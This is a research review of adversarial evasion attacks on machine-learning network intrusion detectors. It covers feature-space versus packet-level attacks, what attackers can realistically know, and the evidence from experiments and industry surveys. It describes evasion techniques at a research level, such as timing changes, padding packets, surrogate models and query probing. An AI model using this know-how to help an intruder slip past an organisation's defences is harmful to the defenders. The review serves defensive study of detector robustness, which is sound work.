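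The results also depended heavily on chance. The random forest caught more than 80 percent of unseen port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three, and the runs differed only in the random choices in sampling and training.

On average, two anomaly detectors caught 10.5 and 4.6 percent of attacks, less than any of the four classifiers, although such detectors are meant to catch unseen attacks. Zaro explains that benign traffic includes many odd but harmless flows, and at a false-positive rate of 1 percent an attack has to look stranger than nearly all of them to be caught.

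On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the gap was 16.5 points for the random forest, 28.1 for XGBoost and 67.9 for the convolutional network. It also persisted on CIC-IDS2017 when Zaro tested three of the detectors on later flows than their training data. A detector's robustness score is therefore a poor estimate of how well it will detect new attacks. An intruder may find it much easier to switch to a kind of attack the detector wasn't trained on than to disguise a known one.

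Zaro's attacker was in some ways stronger than a real one. It could query the detector's score without limit and directly change averages that depend partly on the server's replies. A weaker attacker would leave the robustness figures the same or higher. Other features of the experiment may have made the detectors look more robust than they are. Zaro had no exact search for the neural networks, so a better attack might evade them more often. The main experiment also split flows at random, which put nearly identical flows from one attack session into both the training and the test data. When Zaro tested on later flows instead, the convolutional network's lowest detection rate at budgets up to 0.2 fell from 90.9 to 80.3 percent. The test sets contained only 221 botnet flows and 32 web attacks per run, and Zaro drew no conclusions about either family separately.

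A record can also satisfy all eight identities even though no sequence of packets would produce it. Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generating traffic-level adversarial examples from feature-level specifications* that the usual methods work on features and do not respect the rules that apply to the traffic itself.

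## From altered numbers back to packets, 2019 to 2026

To use an altered record, an attacker has to send packets that feature extraction turns into that record, or into one close enough to evade detection, and the packets still have to carry out the attack. This applies even to records that obey every known rule of network traffic. From 2019, researchers tried to close this gap between records and packets. Some altered the packets themselves, while others kept editing records, but under stricter rules, and still called the results adversarial traffic.

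### Why a gradient does not lead to packets

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) set out the difficulty in general terms in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They worked on malware, but their definitions apply equally to traffic. Let z be a real object, such as a program or the packets of a connection, and φ(z) the feature vector that a detector computes from it. If φ is invertible, the attacker can recover the altered object from the altered features. If φ is differentiable but not invertible, the attacker can follow the gradient back through it to the object, as image attacks do to reach the pixels.

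The feature extraction function for flows, φ, has no inverse, because different exchanges of packets can give the same record. It also has no useful gradient, because packets come in whole numbers and the program counts them, sorts them into connections and picks out the largest and smallest. An attacker can still compute which feature values would fool the model, but can't tell from the model's gradient which packets would produce those values, or whether any would. Pierazzi and colleagues call this difficulty the inverse feature-mapping problem.

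The login attempt from the first section has 12 forward packets in two seconds. If those packets hold 1,200 bytes in total, their mean size is 100 bytes. An attack on the feature vector might raise the mean to 110 and change nothing else, but no traffic can produce that result, because the mean is the total divided by the number of packets. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the same example. With 12 packets, the total has to rise to 1,320 bytes, which also raises the forward data rate from 600 to 660 bytes per second. If the attacker puts all 120 extra bytes into one packet, the spread of packet sizes changes too. Adding 10 bytes to every packet keeps the spread the same but raises the smallest and largest sizes.

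Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. They write the features of the altered object as

φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η

where T is the series of changes to the object, x the original feature vector, δ* the change that the attack on the features asked for, and η the side effects. The side effects don't follow the gradient, so they may help the attacker or get in the way. If δ* was the change that fools the model most confidently, side effects can't improve on it and will often make it worse. An attack like DeepFool's, which stops just past the decision boundary, leaves very little room for them.

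Other features depend on the victim. The login record includes the size of the smallest packet the server sent back. The server's software determines that size, and the attacker can't pad another machine's packets. A different request might draw a different reply, but the attacker would have to try it to find out, and the new request might no longer serve the attack.

### Four requirements for a real attack

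Image researchers usually required the change to be small. Pierazzi and colleagues replaced this with four requirements on the altered object, and argued that limiting the change in its features matters less when the object has to be real.

- *Available transformations* are the changes the attacker is able to make. The sender of an attack can delay its own packets or send additional ones, but can't edit the replies.
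- *Preserved semantics* means that the object still does what it did before. No method can establish this for every program, so Pierazzi and colleagues define it as passing a chosen set of tests. For traffic, the natural test is to send the packets and see what happens to the target.
- *Plausibility* means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it, which usually takes human judgement to check.
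- *Robustness to preprocessing* means that no step before the model undoes the change. Software that strips unused code from a program could remove an alteration, and so could a network device that discards irregular packets before the detector sees them.

They also proved two results linking features to objects. The first is that a real attack exists only if some change to the feature vector fools the model while staying within the limits of real objects. A proof that no such change exists would therefore rule out real attacks. Zaro's solver gave such proofs for nearly all the flows it tested against a random forest. But those proofs cover only changes to certain features within a fixed budget, and an intruder sending real packets has no reason to stay within that budget.

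The second result is that success on the feature vector guarantees a real attack if the attacker can move every feature to any permitted value. Images meet this condition because an attacker can set each pixel individually, but traffic does not. A corollary extends the guarantee to attackers who have that much control over only some of the features, provided they change only those. Studies that edit only selected columns of a flow record assume this control, usually without showing that the attacker has it.

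To show that the requirements could be met, Pierazzi and colleagues attacked an Android malware detector, assuming that the attacker knew everything about it. They copied working pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones, without removing anything, and evaded both the detector and a version hardened against such attacks. Producing an altered app took a few minutes on average. Their success may not carry over to networks, because an app's developer controls the whole file, while an intruder controls only one side of a connection.

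### Attacks that changed the packets

Simidžioski (2021), in *Adversarial Traffic Modifications for the Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found that writing the output of FGSM, an image attack, straight into packets produced packets that the receiving machine would drop. Simidžioski then added a penalty to the attack for breaking network protocol rules, which came from the official specifications and a large collection of internet traffic, and kept some features fixed. The new attack altered individual packets, and Simidžioski tested it on detectors that classify flows.

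Most of the packets from this second attack were valid and reached the target network correctly. Simidžioski concluded that realistic evasion was possible, but that finding out whether the original attacks still worked would take more experiments. For example, a password guess can arrive in a valid packet and still fail because the alteration disrupted the login.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020), by Han, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University, which assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the model and never sees its classifications. They knew of only one earlier attack that used adversarial machine learning to alter traffic, by Hashemi, Cusack and Keller in 2019, and it required full knowledge of the detector. Han and colleagues' attacker needs a sample of normal traffic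 and, in the main experiments, exact knowledge of the features. That sample came from the same datasets as the test traffic, so it was probably more representative than what an outsider could collect.

The attacker could change the timing of its own packets and add new ones that the target should ignore, but could not delete or reorder anything. Ptacek and Newsham had exploited the same difference between the packets a detector processes and those the target accepts. Han and colleagues also limited the extra packets and time. In the more generous setting, the attacker could add up to 50% more packets and take up to five times as long.

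The attack begins in the feature space, where a generative network similar to IDSGAN's produces feature vectors that look benign but lie close to the malicious ones. These vectors only guide a search through possible changes to the packets, so no traffic has to match them exactly. For each candidate change, the program extracts the features again and measures their distance from the generated vectors. The detector therefore receives features extracted from actual packets, including any side effects of the changes.

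Han and colleagues replayed the original and altered packets on a test network to check that the attacks still worked. The table shows the results against Kitsune, the anomaly detector that Clements and colleagues had attacked by editing its inputs. The evasion rate is the percentage by which the number of flagged malicious packets fell. In the third column, the attacker did not know any of Kitsune's features and guessed them from those that detectors commonly use.

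| Traffic | Evasion rate, features known | Evasion rate, features unknown | Result of the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet scan for open devices | 99.4 | 83.5 | Same 8 devices found, in 3 times the time |
| Fuzzing (malformed input meant to expose flaws) | 98.7 | 82.7 | Effect on target not measured |
| Port scan | 97.7 | 35.6 | Same 3 open ports found, in 4 times the time |
| Flood using SSDP, a device-discovery protocol | 78.5 | 53.2 | Effect not measured; bandwidth down 39 percent |
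| Password guessing | 71.8 | 49.5 | Same 60 guesses sent, in 4 times the time; success not measured |
| Distributed flood | 55.9 | 33.1 | Effect not measured; bandwidth down 36 percent |

Han and colleagues conclude that the attacks kept their effect in all six cases, but they measured the effect only for the two scans. The evidence for those is good, because the altered scans found everything the originals had found, and an intruder can often wait a few seconds longer. For password guessing, they argue that the outcome must be the same if every guess is still sent, which is reasonable as long as the server doesn't limit how long a login may take.

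The argument is much weaker for the floods, whose bandwidth fell by more than a third. Han and colleagues had no details of the original targets and could not test whether the weaker floods would still have overwhelmed them. Catillo and colleagues' objection to altered flood records therefore applies to some altered packets too. The distributed flood was also the hardest to hide. Its original anomaly scores were many orders of magnitude higher than those of the other attacks. The alterations cut its scores by more than 99.9 percent on average, but many packets stayed above the threshold.

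An evasion rate per packet is also a poor guide to whether an operator would notice the attack. Kitsune had flagged roughly 7,400 packets of the botnet scan, so an evasion rate of 99.4 percent leaves about 40 still flagged, and one may be enough to start an investigation. In the distributed flood, more than 4,000 packets would still have raised an alarm.

Knowledge of the features mattered more for some attacks than for others. Han and colleagues write that an attacker without this knowledge loses less than 20 percent, measured by the average fall in the detector's score. But for port scans, even that measure dropped from 54.6 to 26.3 percent, and the evasion rate fell by nearly two-thirds.

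Kitsune was also an unusually easy target. Spacing the botnet's packets out at random hid 63 percent of them from Kitsune, which suggests that the high success against it was partly due to its being very sensitive to timing. Han and colleagues also tested six models that used flow features from CICFlowMeter, the kind of record most of the earlier studies had edited, on botnet and flood traffic. The evasion rate was between 26 and 50 percent in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and traffic, and 85 percent in the other. Studies that edited such records directly had often reported success close to 100 percent.

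Han and colleagues' attack did better than their version of the 2019 attack, even though the 2019 attack had access to the detector's scores. The earlier search must therefore have missed many changes that would have worked, and theirs may have missed some too, which a better search might find. Their results are best read as showing what one method achieved, since a detector that withstood it could still fail against another.

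The attack has two further limits in live use. It works on a recording, so an intruder would have to calculate all the changes in advance and send the packets as planned, however the target replied. Other people's traffic could also disturb features that describe everything sent to one destination. Han and colleagues consider this a minor problem because Kitsune has no features based on the destination alone, but NSL-KDD has several, including counts of recent connections to the same host.

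The experiments are strong evidence that an attacker who controls only the sending side can hide much of a scan from a learned detector without querying it. Removing vulnerable features may be a defence. When Han and colleagues removed the 20 percent of features that the attack could steer most easily, evasion fell by more than half in most cases, and the detectors' performance on ordinary traffic changed by less than 5 percent. Adversarial training on altered feature vectors helped much less, because it covered only particular values and the attacker could still find other packets that moved the vulnerable features.

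Debicha, Cochez and colleagues (2023) also objected that most studies ignored the step from altered features back to real traffic. Their stated goal was botnet traffic that avoids detection and still performs all its malicious functions. *Adv-Bot* uses realistic recordings of botnet traffic, assumes an attacker without access to the model, and reports that evasion remains entirely possible under as many practical constraints as the researchers could include. A botnet is a favourable case for the attacker, who may control both ends of the connection, the infected machine and the server that sends it commands.

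### Records edited under traffic rules

Two later papers reported good results from attacks that changed no packets. Zhang, Han and colleagues published the first in 2024, and two of them, including Han, were among the Tsinghua researchers. The attacker makes adversarial records using a surrogate model and never queries the target. A neural network alone was a poor surrogate for detectors based on decision trees. On two sets of traffic from CIC-IDS2017, records made to fool such a network fooled XGBoost only 0.6 and 3.4 percent of the time. The team therefore combined neural networks and trees in one surrogate and concentrated the changes on features that were important to the model and easy to exploit.

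The method followed three rules meant to keep the altered records realistic. It did not change any feature if doing so might break the protocol or the network attack. It kept every other feature within the range observed for that type of network attack, and it recalculated features that depend on others, such as the mean packet size. The average success rate was about 70 percent, roughly 30 percentage points higher than earlier methods achieved. Even with 1 percent of the target's training data, the attacker succeeded at least 90 percent of the time, though in that test the surrogate was the same type of model as the target.

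In one experiment, the researchers set up 12 servers, generated normal traffic and four types of attack, and extracted flow features from the recorded packets. The experiment appears under the heading of a real environment, which makes it look like a test on live traffic. The attacker knew a tenth of the data and half of the features. The table shows the detection rates in percent.

| Attack | Before alteration | After alteration |
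|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 92 | 12 |
| Password guessing | 95 | 5 |
| Port scan | 97 | 13 |
| Distributed flood | 98 | 16 |

But the attack changed features already extracted from real packets, and nobody sent the altered traffic. Zhang, Han and colleagues acknowledge that they used restricted attacks on features to imitate attacks on traffic, and they leave the generation of real packets to other research. They report no test of whether the attacks would still have worked. They also concede that their rules are hard to apply to Kitsune's features, each of which summarises a changing history of packets. Their 70 percent success rate against Kitsune is therefore less reliable than their results for flow records.

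According to a corollary by Pierazzi and colleagues, editing features would be enough if the attacker could set the chosen features freely. This condition is nearly met for some features. Zhang, Han and colleagues found that the easiest features to exploit in botnet traffic were the duration of the flow, the total time between forward packets and the shortest idle period, and a sender can influence all three by waiting. For floods, however, the list also included the ratio of packets received to packets sent, which the server largely determines as it collapses under the flood.

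In *NetDiffuser*, Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) moved further from the packets, altering only flow records and never rebuilding any packets, though they call the results adversarial traffic. They borrowed another method from image generation, the diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise step by step into realistic data. At each step, their attack changes the emerging flow record slightly to push it towards a wrong classification, and the next step brings it back towards what real records look like. The attacker has full access to the detector.

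Kumar and colleagues grouped features that rise and fall together in the data and let the attack change only those outside the groups, 30 of 77 in CIC-IDS2017. This replaces an expert's judgement with a calculation, but like Merzouk and colleagues' proposal to find links between features through correlations, it can miss a strict rule. Correlations also don't show who controls a feature. Kumar and colleagues list the size of the smallest packet in the backward direction as changeable, although the server determines it in the login example.

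Their success rates aren't comparable with the others either, because they measured how much accuracy the detector lost on the records left after a filter meant to remove adversarial examples. This measure counts false alarms as well as missed attacks, and it includes any harm the filter does. The largest advantage they report is 29.93 percentage points over FGSM, on a dataset of distributed floods. In that experiment, without the filter, their attack lowered the detector's accuracy only from 99.82 to 97.39 percent, while FGSM lowered it to 66.04 percent. With the filter, accuracy under their attack fell to 64.37 percent, presumably because the filter removed many records that the detector had classified correctly.

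The result does show a weakness in the filter, which performed much better against FGSM's cruder changes. Kumar and colleagues also found that their altered records were statistically much closer to the originals than FGSM's, and took this as a sign of realistic traffic. Statistical closeness makes a record harder to identify as artificial, but it doesn't show that a sender could produce the record or that the attack would still work.

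## What the attacker is assumed to know, 2021 to 2026

An intruder who can turn an altered record into working packets still has to know which alterations would fool the detector. Most early studies assumed that the intruder could learn this from full access to the model or from an unlimited number of its verdicts. From 2021, researchers asked how an intruder could get either one, and concluded that very few could. An intruder who guesses some of the features and gets no feedback is much more plausible, but the methods available to that intruder are less reliable.

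### Five powers instead of one scale

The usual scale from white-box to black-box combines several kinds of knowledge that an attacker may have separately. IDSGAN's attacker, for example, knew nothing about the detector's internals but had to know all of its features and collect perhaps millions of its verdicts. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) instead described attackers by five separate "powers" in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They considered an intruder who already controls at least one machine inside the monitored network and wants to take over more without being noticed.

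| Power | Possible levels | How realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | None, read, write | Any reliable access is unlikely |
| Feature set | None, partial, full | Partial knowledge is realistic, full knowledge hard to get |
| Model | None, partial, full | Any knowledge of its internals is unlikely |
| The detector's answers | None, limited, unlimited | A few uncertain answers are possible; unlimited answers require a copy of the product or control of the detector |
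| Depth of manipulation | Traffic or feature vector | Changing traffic is realistic; editing the feature vector requires control of feature extraction |

Apruzzese and colleagues judged that the most realistic attacker changes only traffic, knows some of the features, and sees neither the training data nor the detector's outputs. They thought someone of average skill could mount such an attack with few resources. These are expert judgements based on how organisations usually install and protect intrusion detection systems, and they did not measure how often intruders obtain each capability.

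They then sorted the attacks published up to March 2021. Only five of the 38 attack scenarios in their table altered traffic, while the others edited feature vectors, an approach they considered among the least realistic. Every study that let the attacker query the detector assumed the attacker saw all the answers, and few limited the number of queries.

Apruzzese and colleagues examined three of the studies more closely. Aiken and Scott-Hayward (2019) assumed only that the attacker knew some of the detector's features, a scenario Apruzzese and colleagues rated realistic. Their changes to the traffic lowered the detection rate from 99.9 to 70 percent. Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a program by trial and error to disguise botnet traffic, and it evaded the detector almost 80 percent of the time after a few dozen queries. Apruzzese and colleagues considered this somewhat less feasible because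 the program had to see the detector's output, but they doubted that so few queries would prompt anyone to investigate.

Li and colleagues (2018) poisoned the training data by adding misleading samples, which cut the detectors' accuracy from over 95 percent to nearly 50. Apruzzese and colleagues rated this attack as unrealistic because the attacker had to be able to read the whole training set and add to it. The detector still caught most of the malicious traffic under the attack with the weakest assumptions, but the three studies used different detectors and data, so their results are only loosely comparable.

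### Gradients and verdicts

An attacker needs the model to compute a gradient. An organisation that builds its own detector usually keeps it on a machine that only a few administrators can reach, and may store the readable source code somewhere else. Even the customers of a commercial product may know little about the model inside it. An intruder who took over the detector would have simpler and more reliable ways to stay hidden than adversarial examples.

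An attacker without access to the model could send disguised traffic and try to learn whether the detector flagged it. But each attempt puts more suspicious traffic on the network, where other defences may notice it. Spreading the attempts over days or weeks makes them less conspicuous but gives the defenders more time. The alerts also go to the administrator's console, so the attacker may not learn that traffic was flagged until somebody acts on an alert.

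Apruzzese and colleagues identified three situations in which an attacker could see answers more directly:

- The detector is connected to a system that automatically blocks what it flags. The intruder can then check which connections get through, but has to know that such a system exists and that it blocks this kind of traffic.
- The intruder gains access to the detector's logs or console, which they considered unlikely.
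- The intruder obtains the same commercial product and tests it privately.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, add that an attacker who could freely read the verdicts would hardly need gradients. Such an attacker could keep trying changes until one worked. In their view, an intruder with that much access is no longer a problem for machine learning to solve. That goes too far for detectors that block traffic automatically, where an intruder might learn a few verdicts without controlling anything but the sending machine. If each attempt risks discovery, a method that needs 30 attempts instead of 3,000 could make the difference between an attack that is practical and one that isn't.

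*Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) also proposes side-channel probing, in which the attacker infers how a detector behaves from indirect signs of its activity.

### What a surrogate requires

An attacker who instead relies on a surrogate model needs traffic similar to the target's to train it on, and has to know or guess which features the target uses.

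In 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues were fairly optimistic that an attacker could guess which features a detector uses. All network detectors analyse packets or summaries of them, so their feature sets overlap, and an expert can expect them to include features such as connection duration. elShehaby and Matrawy stress that no guess is certain. Anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its input consists of pixels, whereas a change to a packet affects a detector only if it alters a feature the engineers selected and that alteration survives any scaling or other processing they apply.

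Many studies avoid this problem by giving the attacker the feature set and still calling the attack black-box. For example, elShehaby and Matrawy argue that an attack on anomaly detectors by Kuppa and colleagues (2019) assumes too much detailed knowledge to be called black-box. How much this knowledge matters depends on the attack. Han and colleagues found that having to guess Kitsune's features hurt the attacker much more for a port scan than for a botnet scan.

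elShehaby and Matrawy also criticise Adv-Bot, the botnet attack by Debicha, Cochez and colleagues, for assuming that the attacker has half of the target's training data. An infected machine can record the traffic that reaches it, but its owner's security team will not have labelled that traffic, and it may be a poor sample of the whole network.

Half the data is certainly generous, but an attacker may manage with much less, as Zhang, Han and colleagues did when their surrogate was the same type of model as the target. Even a small sample from the same dataset may be more useful than a large one from elsewhere, because it covers the same test network and staged attacks. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) call for more research on whether adversarial examples transfer between models trained on different datasets.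 An intruder who has never seen the target's data would depend on this kind of transfer.

### Secrecy as protection

All these obstacles depend on the operator keeping the detector secret, which many security researchers consider weak protection. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) summarises these researchers' position that a system should remain secure even if its design becomes known, and that tests should assume the worst case because nobody can rule out that a powerful attacker will one day target the model. Wagner and Soto made a similar argument in 2002.

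Commercial detectors are the most clearly exposed, because an attacker who buys the same product as the target can query it without limit and without alerting the target. In 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues pointed out that the attacker must first find out which product the target uses, then pay for it and imitate the target's network and settings. They thought only skilled and highly motivated attackers could do this. They also warned that an attacker who broke into a vendor and controlled its training data might be able to attack every customer.

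A study of Google Chrome by Liang and colleagues (2016), described by Apruzzese and colleagues, shows that secrecy may help little once attackers have a copy of the detector. Chrome contained a model that warned users about phishing pages. The model's code was unreadable, but anyone could build a page, open it in the browser and see whether a warning appeared. Liang and colleagues worked out the type of model, its parameters and its most important features, then disguised a phishing page so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. A network detector usually runs on a protected server, where outsiders can't experiment like this, but buying a copy would remove much of that protection.

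An insider could also reveal the features or the model. elShehaby and Matrawy consider this highly unlikely, but give no figures for how often it happens. The possibility is a good reason to test a detector against an attacker who knows everything about it. Such attackers may still be rare, so a high success rate under full access is weak evidence of how likely an operator is to face the attack.

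### The attack tree

elShehaby and Matrawy first released their paper in 2023 and revised it in March 2026. For the revision, they reviewed evasion attacks published from 2022 on, to see whether researchers had begun to make more practical assumptions. They found that most still gave the attacker generous access.

ElShehaby and Matrawy organised the requirements as an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it branching out below. At some branching points the attacker needs only one of the branches, and at others all of them. The branches end in basic prerequisites, and the two put question marks on those they considered doubtful.

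One main type of attack alters the feature vector. The attacker must have access to the vector, identify which features can change, and have up-to-date knowledge of the model. The other type alters packets, which are easier to access. But the attacker must keep the packets valid and the attack harmful, deal with side effects on other features, and work out which packets would produce the desired features. That last step also requires knowledge of the features and the model.

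The tree shows how many conditions a targeted attack has to meet at once, but it contains no estimate of how likely an attacker is to meet any of them. elShehaby and Matrawy also write that existing attacks on packets were not evaluated to see whether the altered traffic is still malicious. That is too sweeping, since Han and colleagues had confirmed that two altered scans were still malicious.

ElShehaby and Matrawy considered three routes at least partly feasible: changing packets at random, probing through side channels, and training a surrogate on current data from the target. Random changes are the simplest because they require no knowledge of the model and no feedback. But they work inconsistently and can make an attack easier to detect, and an attacker who can't see the model's verdicts can't tell whether the changes helped or hurt.

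### A day of retraining

elShehaby and Matrawy also tested what happens when the model does not stay fixed, as most image attacks assume. They gave the attacker full access to the model and direct control of the feature vector, but let the knowledge go out of date.

One group of researchers trained a linear support vector machine, a convolutional network and a neural network with two hidden layers on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The dataset's records are divided by day, which let them simulate daily retraining of a detector. For each new day, they combined its records with those of earlier days and trained on a random sample of the combined set. The training data contained no adversarial examples. They generated FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks using one day's model, then tested them on that model and on the models from the next two days.

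The table gives the results for PGD in percent.

| Detector | Measure | No attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Accuracy | 99.7 | 75.0 | 94.6 | 92.9 |
| Neural network | Detection rate | 100 | 50.1 | 89.6 | 86.1 |
| Convolutional network | Accuracy | 99.7 | 58.4 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| Convolutional network | Detection rate | 100 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 98.2 |
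| Support vector machine | Accuracy | 99.8 | 15.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Support vector machine | Detection rate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Retraining removed most of the danger. After a day of it, accuracy was back above 90 percent for every detector and all three attacks, but the detection rates were more mixed. Against the convolutional network, even the fresh attack hid only 8 percent of the malicious records, and most of the lost accuracy came from false alarms. The attack on the other neural network hid half of the malicious records on the first day, 10 percent a day later and 14 percent the day after that, when the intruder's knowledge was two days old. Without the attack, that detector missed almost none.

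elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that if a model keeps changing, a carefully computed alteration becomes comparable to random noise. They did not test random noise for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether the outdated gradients had become that useless.

The experiment covered only three days of one dataset and fairly simple models. The dataset's makers had staged different attacks on different days, so each retraining may have changed the models more than a day of ordinary traffic would. This could explain why the support vector machine went from missing every altered record to catching them all. elShehaby and Matrawy did not try attacks designed to survive a change of model, although Carlini and Wagner had shown that adversarial examples transfer better when they cause more confident mistakes. elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge that an update can leave a detector vulnerable to old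 adversarial examples, or make it misclassify inputs it used to classify correctly.

Retraining could also let an intruder influence the model, because some of the intruder's traffic may end up in the new training data. Apruzzese and colleagues considered this in 2021 and thought it too unreliable for an intruder to depend on, since the intruder can't see which samples the operator uses.

### What attackers do and what companies allow

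*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, including researchers at Meta and Norton, supports its title's claim about attackers' behaviour with case studies from outside network intrusion detection.

Facebook's spam detector has four layers. The upper layers stop large-scale abuse, including attempts to learn about the system through repeated queries, often without machine learning. Few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful, and a spammer can't easily tell which layer made the decision. The same may be true of an intrusion detector. Some systems send traffic that matches a known attack pattern down a separate path that bypasses the model, so fooling the model would not help.

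Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In a conference presentation of the work, they reported that in July 2022 alone the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, the vast majority of them unlike anything in its training data. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the researchers examined 100 potentially adversarial pages and found simple tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

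Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used gradients, but their sample could easily have missed such attacks. The sample included only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have left out any page that fooled the detector completely. A finished page also may not show how its maker chose the changes. The group concedes on its conference poster that real attackers may compute gradients, though nobody can prove it yet.

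The case studies are better evidence that attackers often don't need gradients. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The winning team was the last to submit and the third-placed team the first, so the query counts left out much of the effort behind the attacks, namely the experts' time.

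Researchers seldom measure the money or effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89 percent tested only neural networks and 63 percent focused on images. Three gave a cost in money, and none counted the human effort. They quote a public comment by Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, that the expensive part of an adversarial example is engineering a tool that can produce varied attacks without obvious identifying marks, not the optimisation.

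Practitioners had shown little concern about adversarial examples in earlier surveys too. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed people at 28 organisations, and one security analyst said that the threat "looks futuristic" compared with malware and targeted phishing emails. But the interviews also showed that most security engineers could not detect attacks on their models, so their lack of concern is weak evidence that such attacks were rare.

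Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry about the access their systems gave outsiders. Only 4.1 percent described a system that gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, while 34.6 percent described one that allowed a black-box attack. Of the respondents, 48.1 percent said that outsiders could not query their model, and 71.6 percent said that outsiders could not access the training data.

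Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that attacks need with the number that companies allow. Of 11 black-box attacks from an earlier review, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8 percent of survey participants reported a limit in that range, which Grosse and colleagues took as a sign that researchers were studying an uncommon situation. The mismatch is smaller than that figure suggests, because an attack that needs 100 queries also works on a system that allows more, and nearly 29 percent of participants allowed at least 100.

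The answers were self-reported, and about a quarter of participants skipped at least one of the main questions about access, so the true shares could be higher. Only 13.7 percent of participants worked for cybersecurity companies, and the survey had no questions about intrusion detectors. The systems most similar to intrusion detectors were probably the 7.4 percent that accepted inputs from outsiders but kept the outputs private.

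## Tests on packets, real networks and recorded attackers

Surveys of who can query a model give only indirect evidence about attacks on intrusion detectors. Experiments give more direct evidence, which is stronger when the experiment is closer to what an intruder would do. An experimenter can edit a table of features, alter recorded packets, send an altered attack across a network, or test a detector that an organisation relies on. There may also be records of real intruders who used such methods.

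In *What is the Problem Space?*, Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026) found that the great majority of published experiments altered existing data. They gathered 316 papers published up to the end of 2024, kept the 201 that mentioned adversarial attacks, examples or perturbations at least three times, and read those to see where each experiment made its changes. Only 12 of the 201, about 6 percent, collected new data from a real network.

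That share may be slightly too low, because the search began partly from 88 papers on the security of machine learning in general, most of them about images, and a search for the word "adversarial" would not have removed those. But even if all 88 were among the 201, the share would only rise to about 11 percent. Collecting new traffic is also a modest requirement, because a paper can meet it without sending an altered attack and checking that it still works.

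| Evidence | What a successful evasion establishes | Published work |
|---|---|---|
| Edited feature table | The model misclassifies certain rows | Most studies |
| Recorded packets altered, features extracted again | Packets can have features that fool the model | 5 of 38 attack scenarios published up to March 2021 altered traffic |
| Altered attack sent over a network, effect checked | An attack can work and still pass the detector | Very few; Han and colleagues confirmed the effect of two scans |
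| Detector in operation | An organisation's actual defences can fail | No clear example for learned intrusion detectors; one for an email service |
| Attacker observed | People outside research use the method | No documented case against an intrusion detector |

A study's title does not reliably show where it belongs in this table. NetDiffuser's "adversarial traffic" consisted of edited records. In *Penetrating the Power Grid*, Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek set out to model realistic attacks on intrusion detection in electricity networks. Their attacker is an insider with administrative access and limited knowledge of the detector. FGSM and JSMA, two of the image attacks, worsened the performance of all three detectors they tested, which were a random forest, XGBoost and naive Bayes.

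The data came from a public dataset that Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory recorded on a small test grid with two generators and four circuit breakers. Of its 128 features, 116 are electrical measurements such as voltages, currents and phase angles, and the other 12 come from logs. An attacker would have to falsify the measurements, because padding or delaying packets would not change a voltage reading. The false values would also have to be consistent, since the recorded impedance depends on the voltage and the current. Falsified measurements were already among the attacks the detectors were supposed to catch. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about disguising network traffic, although an insider who controls the measuring devices might be able to make similar changes.

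### Faults in the benchmark tables

Edited tables would be better evidence if the original tables described traffic accurately. In *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets*, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023) write that in most papers in the field, researchers propose a detector, train and test it on one or more public datasets, and report outstanding performance. Catillo and colleagues question whether this is real progress.

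The most popular of these datasets contain errors. Zaro reports that in 2021 Engelen and colleagues found systematic mistakes in CIC-IDS2017, in the labels and in how the extraction program had assembled packets into flows, and released a corrected version. A year later, Liu and colleagues measured how common such errors were in several datasets and published improved versions. Lanvin and colleagues showed that the errors substantially changed reported detection performance.

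Even the improved version needed more cleaning. Removing rows with missing or infinite values left 2,099,971 flows. Zaro then deleted exact duplicates, along with any feature vector that appeared under more than one label, since no detector could classify such a vector correctly every time. These two steps removed 384,774 flows, about 18 percent of the remaining total. Zaro also counted flows marked as "attempted" attacks as benign, as the makers of the improved dataset recommend, so whether some flows count as attacks depends partly on a convention.

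The remaining flows were very unevenly spread across attack types, with 171,634 unique flows from single-source denial-of-service attacks but only 104 from attacks on websites and 11 from Heartbleed, a flaw that leaks a server's memory. An average success rate over all malicious flows in such a table mostly reflects the denial-of-service attacks.

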